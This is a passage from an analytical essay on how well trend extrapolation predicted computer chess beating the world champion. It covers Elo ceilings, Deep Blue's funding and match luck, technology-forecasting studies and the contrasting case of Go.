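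These data are better evidence for the trend in ratings over time. Ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year over the whole period, while the computing power that programs used grew by 38% a year. At 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, that growth corresponds to about 34 points a year, most of the yearly gain. The yearly gain is a little below Berliner's, but it continued for more than twenty years after the date he predicted a computer would overtake the world champion.

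Thompson and his co-authors compare their slope with the Deep Blue team's planning figure of 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed, or about 60 points per doubling. That is lower than the 77 points per doubling the team used in its published forecast of a 3400 rating. Deep Blue gained fewer points per doubling than either figure.

### Is there a ceiling near 4000?

If ratings kept rising by 45 points a year from the Swedish list's 3558 in 2020, they would pass 4000 in 2030. Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, argues in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026) that this will never happen, because chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Once a program is strong enough to hold the draw from any normal position, no opponent can gain rating points by beating it, however fast the opponent's computer is. He estimates that programs will reach this level at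 a rating of about 4000.

The argument for a ceiling is sound if chess is a draw with perfect play, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. The figure of 4000 has much less support. Friedel's article consists largely of a conversation with ChatGPT, which drew a curve levelling off at 4000 because he asked for one.

Others have put the ceiling lower. One of Friedel's readers recalled estimating it at about 3800 around 2010, based on how quickly draws increased with ratings and thinking time, but now thinks 3700 may be closer. In *Doubling of time control* (2016), Andreas Strangmüller tested Komodo 9.3 by repeatedly doubling its thinking time, with 3,000 games per match. In the discussion of his results, Laskos estimated that at 3700 to 3800 on the CCRL scale, another doubling would add nothing and Komodo would draw every game against itself.

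Laskos's earlier formula for Houdini gives a much higher limit. Under this formula, the gains from all doublings beyond 4 million positions per move add up to about 1,700 points, which would put the ceiling near 4900, given Houdini's assumed rating of 3200. But the formula came from searches small enough for the faster side to win often, and the later results with Komodo suggest that draws stop the gains much sooner.

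The frequency of draws also makes Friedel's figure look high. In 2021 Stockfish 14 was rated 3745 on CCRL's list for fast games. A perfect player rated 4000 would score 81% against it, which means Stockfish would lose more than 60% of the games. If Stockfish drew 90% and lost the rest, the perfect player's rating would be only about 3780. Top programs draw nearly all their long games from the starting position, which makes the lower figure more plausible, though a perfect player might find ways to win that current programs miss.

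A program's rating also depends on the rating list. In July 2021, CCRL rated Stockfish at 3745, while Thompson and his co-authors put the best version at 3547. In 2017, Regan reported finding no rating above 3230 on the website of the leading computer tournament. These lists use different opponents, time limits and openings, so a ceiling of 4000 on one list could be 3800 on another.

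## Why the dates came out close, and how much was luck

Levy, Berliner and Kurzweil each extended the trend in computers' yearly ratings, and all three projections reached the champion's rating within about three years of Deep Blue's win. A date picked at random from the thirty years after 1990 would have had a one in five chance of coming that close. Part of their success came from chess being unusually well suited to extrapolation. The rest depended on events that no one could have predicted from ratings, such as IBM's decision to pay for the machine.

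### What made chess predictable

Chess ratings put people and machines on one numerical scale, which is rare, so a forecast that a machine would reach 2800 was clear enough to check. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to check old forecasts and found many of them too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and he asked whether a machine that could beat people at chess, but do little else, would count.

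The highest human rating also hardly changed, rising by 97 points, or just over two a year, between Fischer's peak in the early 1970s and Carlsen's in 2014. Machine ratings rose about twenty times as fast. In 1990 Deep Thought was 324 points below 2876, the American equivalent of a FIDE rating of 2800. At 45 points a year, it would need 7.2 years to close the gap, and the champion's improvement would add only about five months.

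Full-width search let programmers make a program stronger by making it faster, without new ideas. Each doubling of speed added less strength at greater depths, but still added some when machines reached the champion's level.

Finally, computer speed grew exponentially, and a steady gain in rating requires exponential growth because each extra ply multiplies the work. If Deep Thought's designers had instead added 750,000 positions per second every year, its speed would have doubled three times in the first seven years and only once in the next eight. Thompson and colleagues found a similar pattern in other fields. For example, each tenfold increase in computing power made temperature forecasts three days ahead more accurate by only a third of a degree Fahrenheit.

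Hardware growth was fairly predictable. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend methods, describes a test in which researchers fitted an exponential curve to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014 and used it to predict the figures up to 2018. All of the real figures fell within the predicted range.

### How far a wrong number moves the date

A calendar trend divides the rating gap by the yearly gain, g. If a forecaster misjudges the gap by e points, the predicted date moves by

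shift = e / g

At 45 points a year, an error of 100 points moves the date by 100/45, or 2.2 years, whether the forecast is made five years ahead or thirty. Few of the forecasters' likely mistakes were that large. For example, confusing the American and FIDE scales near the champion's level gives an error of 76 points on today's conversion, or 1.7 years.

Mistakes about the rate matter more when the gap is large. The table shows how many years a machine would need to reach 2876 at three different rates.

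| Starting year | Best program's rating | Gap | Wait at 35 points a year | Wait at 45 | Wait at 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1600 | 1,276 | 36 years | 28 years | 23 years |
| 1983 | 2203 | 673 | 19 years | 15 years | 12 years |
| 1990 | 2552 | 324 | 9 years | 7 years | 6 years |

In 1974, assuming a gain of 35 rather than 55 rating points a year would have changed the predicted date by 13 years, but by 1990 the same choice changed it by little more than three. Much of the calendar forecasters' accuracy therefore came from starting late, when even a poor estimate of the rate would have given a reasonable date.

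Speed forecasters were also partly protected from their errors, because rating depends on the logarithm of speed. Someone who underestimated the necessary speed by a factor of ten was wrong by 3.3 doublings, or five years if speed doubled every 18 months. But their estimates of the necessary speed differed by a factor of 73, which amounts to more than nine years at the same pace.

### Errors that added up and errors that cancelled

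In 1990, the Deep Thought team expected the hardware too soon and overestimated the gain from each doubling of speed. Both mistakes made the predicted date too early, so they did not cancel out. The team still built a machine that could win because they had planned for much more speed than they needed, which left room to fall well short of the plan.

Two errors would have cancelled for a forecaster who combined the team's 77 points per doubling with ordinary growth in computer speed. At one doubling every 18 months, the yearly gain would be

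(12 / 18) × 77 ≈ 51 points

In fact, speed doubled about eight times in the seven years to 1997, and each doubling came with about 46 points:

(8.06 / 7) × 46 ≈ 53 points

The two results are almost the same, although the forecaster would have overestimated the rating gain from each doubling of speed by two thirds and greatly underestimated how fast speed would grow. The next table shows when a machine would reach 2800, starting from Deep Thought's mid-1990 rating, converted to 2482 FIDE.

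| Growth in speed | Points per doubling | Points per year | Machine reaches 2800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 18 months | 77 | 51 | 1996 |
| Every 18 months | 46 | 31 | late 2000 |
| As it happened | 77 | 89 | 1994 |
| As it happened | 46 | 53 | 1996 |

The date came out close by luck, since correcting only one of the errors would have made it worse. Someone forecasting from hardware speed has no good rebuttal to this objection.

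Levy and Berliner measured the yearly rating gain directly, so they did not need to know how many points each doubling of speed added or how often speed doubled. Kurzweil also based his date on the yearly gain, but he attributed that gain to computers searching one ply deeper every four and a half years. That explanation implies a gain of 68 points per doubling of speed and a doubling every 18 months. Both figures were wrong for the years that followed, in opposite directions.

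### A machine built for one opponent

Speed grew so fast because IBM paid for it. Chabris reports that by February 1996 the company had put almost 25 person-years into the project, and that the parallel computer that coordinated the chess chips cost $2.5 million. According to Thompson and colleagues, the cost of the hardware used for chess peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and has fallen since.

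If IBM had cancelled the project, as it nearly did, a computer would probably have beaten the world champion much later. Programs on ordinary computers passed the best human rating in about 2005 or 2006, and Deep Fritz beat Kramnik in 2006. Measured against 2006, Berliner's forecast would have been eight years early and Levy's twelve.

Still, the funding was only partly luck, because companies had increasing reason to pay for the last few hundred rating points as machines approached the champion's level. The Association for Computing Machinery, which organised the 1996 match, estimated that it drew free US publicity worth over $125 million in advertising, many times the cost of the computer. Control Data and Cray had lent their fastest computers to earlier chess programs, so the ratings that Levy and Berliner extrapolated already reflected a good deal of sponsorship.

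This makes a well-funded challenge in the 1990s fairly likely, but it does not explain why the challenge succeeded in 1997. Only one company built such a machine, and for years its chip depended on a single engineer. A forecaster who allowed for the possibility that nobody would fund such a machine should have given a range from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s.

### One match of six games

Chance also affected the match result. The table gives a machine's probability of winning a six-game match against the champion, assuming the machine gains 45 rating points a year and about half the games between equal players are drawn.

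| Time of match | Machine's rating minus champion's | Chance that the machine wins the match |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years before the crossing | −180 | 2% |
| 2 years before | −90 | 12% |
| 1 year before | −45 | 23% |
| At the crossing | 0 | 39% |
| 1 year after | +45 | 57% |
| 2 years after | +90 | 73% |

(At the crossing the champion also has a 39% chance, and the remaining 22% or so is the chance of a tied match.)

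If the two sides had played such a match every year, the machine's first win would have had a nearly nine in ten chance of coming within two years of the crossing. So when matches are regular, the luck of a short match can explain an error of a year or two, but seldom more. But IBM's machine played Kasparov in only two full-length matches, and if it had lost the second, in 1997, he might not have faced a comparable machine for years.

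A forecast of when a computer would equal the champion should be judged on playing strength, and the winner of one match is poor evidence of that. Over both matches, Deep Blue scored 5.5 points out of 12, which corresponds to a rating 29 points below Kasparov's. At a gain of 45 points a year, a computer would close that gap in about eight months. Twelve games leave a wide margin of error, and Deep Blue changed between the matches, but the combined score is consistent with computers reaching the champion's strength in the late 1990s, and it would have been even if Kasparov had won the second match.

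Even people close to the project could not have predicted much more. According to Chabris, expert predictions before the 1996 match ranged from a 4–2 win for the machine to a 6–0 win for Kasparov.

### The software inside the trend

Berliner's figure of 45 points a year included improvements in software, but nobody had measured how much they contributed. If half of the gain came from software and programmers had run out of ideas in 1990, machines would have gained 22.5 points a year, and closing Deep Thought's gap would have taken 14 years instead of seven.

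Programmers kept finding new ideas, and this was not only luck. Many teams worked on the problem, and they met at tournaments every year, where they could see which ideas worked. Progress in such a field comes from many small improvements, so it is likely to be fairly regular. AI Impacts found only one notable jump in 34 years of the Swedish list. Ratings also kept rising after 1997, while the money spent on chess hardware fell.

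The hidden software gains therefore caused little error in the predicted dates but more in explanations of the trend. Anyone who credited all 45 points to hardware would have expected too much from a sudden increase in speed, which was part of the mistake behind the rating of 3400.

### The forecasts that people forget

Muehlhauser complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes. Writers list a few old predictions that came true or a few that failed, depending on whether they think such forecasting works. Those who think it does often cite Kurzweil's prediction, frequently along with Berliner's date.

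Computer chess offers several ways around this problem. The 1989 survey collected all its answers before anyone knew which would be right. The median answer was as close as the date from Levy's trend, so the evidence that trends beat the typical expert is weaker than the success of Berliner's date suggests. Levy's review, published after the 1997 match, covered two decades of predictions, so it also records the failures.

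Another check is to apply one rule to the ratings in different years instead of using published forecasts. A straight line from 1957 through the leading program's rating in 1974, 1977, 1983 or 1990 misses the actual date by seven years at most, and the lines through the 1983 and 1990 ratings miss by only one or two. This accuracy depends on a long record, because a line through only the early 1970s, when ratings barely rose, would have been badly wrong.

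Chess may be a famous example of trend forecasting because the method happened to work there, while similar forecasts failed in fields that nobody writes about. The points above don't address this broader selection effect, and testing for it requires evidence from many technologies.

### Trend forecasts outside chess

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine features of a forecast, such as its method, its time horizon and the kind of technology, were related to its accuracy. Only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones.

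However, a larger share of the events predicted by experts had happened than of those predicted by quantitative methods. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Computer chess fits this conclusion well, since most of the experts in the 1989 survey correctly expected a machine to beat the champion, but their dates were spread over decades.

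New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes research that began with 310 forecasts. In an extension for the US Department of Defense, completed in 2012, researchers took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and were able to check 1,055 against later events. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than random guessing. But the researchers could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate, so most of the variation in accuracy remained unexplained.

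Muehlhauser considers such studies weak evidence. He finds their model of random guessing unconvincing and points out that they can't show what caused the differences in accuracy, because the methods weren't randomly assigned. Forecasters can use a quantitative method only where they have data, and a technology with decades of regular data may simply be easier to predict. He commissioned the same researchers to do a follow-up study of long-range forecasts and found its results hard to learn from too.

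Chess had better data than almost any other field, and it belonged to computing, where forecasters of every kind did well. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, checked a hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. Fewer than half arrived on time, but in computing and communications about 80% did. Kahn and Wiener had listed what they thought likely instead of extending trends, so part of the success of computing forecasts came from the field rather than the forecasting method.

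In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues made a fairer comparison, because experts and trend models predicted the same quantities. They compared experts' past estimates of what six energy technologies would cost in 2019 with what simple trend models would have predicted from the data available in earlier years. The models' central forecasts were closer to the real costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges included the real cost more often.

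Almost all of the energy technology forecasts that Meng and colleagues studied, from both experts and models, underestimated progress. They thought the likely reason was that government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. IBM's spending had a similar effect on the speed of chess machines, and extrapolating from earlier speeds would have missed it. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, one of the researchers warned that they had studied a single period and six related technologies, which are much weaker evidence than six independent ones would be.

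The largest tests compare trend methods with each other instead of with experts. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected between 10 and 39 years of cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each year, they fitted several formulas to the earlier years only and used them to predict the later ones. One formula was Moore's law, which they defined as cost falling exponentially with time. Another was Wright's law, under which cost depends on the total number of units ever produced. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was almost as good.

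The reason also explains why the two kinds of chess trend were so hard to tell apart. In most of the 62 cases, production grew exponentially. If cost falls as e^(−mt) and total production grows as e^(gt), then

cost ∝ production^(−m/g)

so a technology that follows one law automatically follows the other. The same happens in chess. While speed doubles at a steady rate, the speed trend and the calendar trend are the same line with different labels on the axis. They separate when speed stops growing steadily, as it did when IBM replaced a machine running at about 5 million positions per second with one that usually ran at about 100 million.

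Trend forecasts of cost become less accurate at longer range, but slowly enough to be useful. From solar-power data ending in 2009, Nagy and colleagues predicted that electricity from household panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range from 3 to 12. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with a range from 0.4 to 11. The likely error grew from a factor of two after 11 years to a factor of about five after 21. In a chess forecast, getting computer speed wrong by a factor of two would be an error of one doubling, worth 40 or 50 rating points.

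Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, showed how to calculate error ranges for technology forecasts. They modeled the costs of 53 technologies as random walks around steady exponential trends. After they adjusted for how erratic each technology was, the forecast errors followed a single distribution, so a forecaster could estimate the likely error in advance. Levy and Berliner gave single years instead of ranges, which made their forecasts look more precise than their data allowed.

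Agreement between two trend methods is also weaker support than it seems. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the errors of Moore's law and Wright's law and found that when one was too high or too low, the other was usually off in the same direction by a similar amount. Kurzweil's search-depth calculation agreed with Berliner's yearly gain in the same way, so Kurzweil could not safely count the agreement as a second piece of evidence.

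More recent work combines trends with expert judgement. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024 for technologies too new to have a long record. Experts rate how complex a design is and how much it must be adapted for each customer, rather than estimating future costs, which they do badly. The researchers then use these ratings to choose a rate of improvement from the records of similar technologies. In a test on wind power and two kinds of solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped the real costs by 83% to 100%.

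### Kurzweil's exception for Go

Kurzweil also judged which problems would yield to steady improvement. He wrote in his 1992 column that deeper search would be enough for chess but not for Go, where players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory. A plan in Go takes so many moves to produce a result that a move-by-move search cannot reach it. The program therefore has to evaluate unfinished positions well, and it cannot do so by counting pieces, because all the stones are alike.

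Extra speed also buys less depth in Go. After one move by each side, a chess game can have reached 400 positions and a game of Go about 130,000. That means about 360 choices per move at the start. Even in the best case for alpha-beta pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work by the square root of 360, or 19, compared with about 6 in chess. A machine a thousand times as fast would search

log 1,000 / log 19 ≈ 2.3 plies deeper in Go

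log 1,000 / log 6 ≈ 3.9 plies deeper in chess

Kurzweil suggested that neural networks, programs that learn to recognise patterns from examples, might supply the missing judgement. The astrophysicist Piet Hut was much more pessimistic. He told the New York Times in 1997 that it might be a hundred years or longer before a computer beat humans at Go. A new search method, which judged moves by playing out many games from each position, greatly improved Go programs from 2006. In 2016, 19 years after Hut's forecast, AlphaGo combined this method with neural networks and beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

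Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo also used at least 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, so hardware mattered in Go too. But computing power explained only 49% of the variation in the ratings of Go programs, compared with 88% in chess. A forecaster who used Thompson and colleagues' fitted lines to work out how much computing power a given rating required would typically be off by a factor of about 6 in chess and 40 in Go.

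Extrapolation thus worked for chess because the designs of the 1970s could reach the champion's level through faster hardware and gradual improvements. Go first required a better way to judge positions, and the date depended on when somebody found one. A forecaster cannot tell from a rating graph which kind of problem he is facing, since a program may improve steadily for years before its design reaches a limit. Kurzweil recognised the difference by thinking about how the two games work, and he then used the yearly gain in ratings only for chess.
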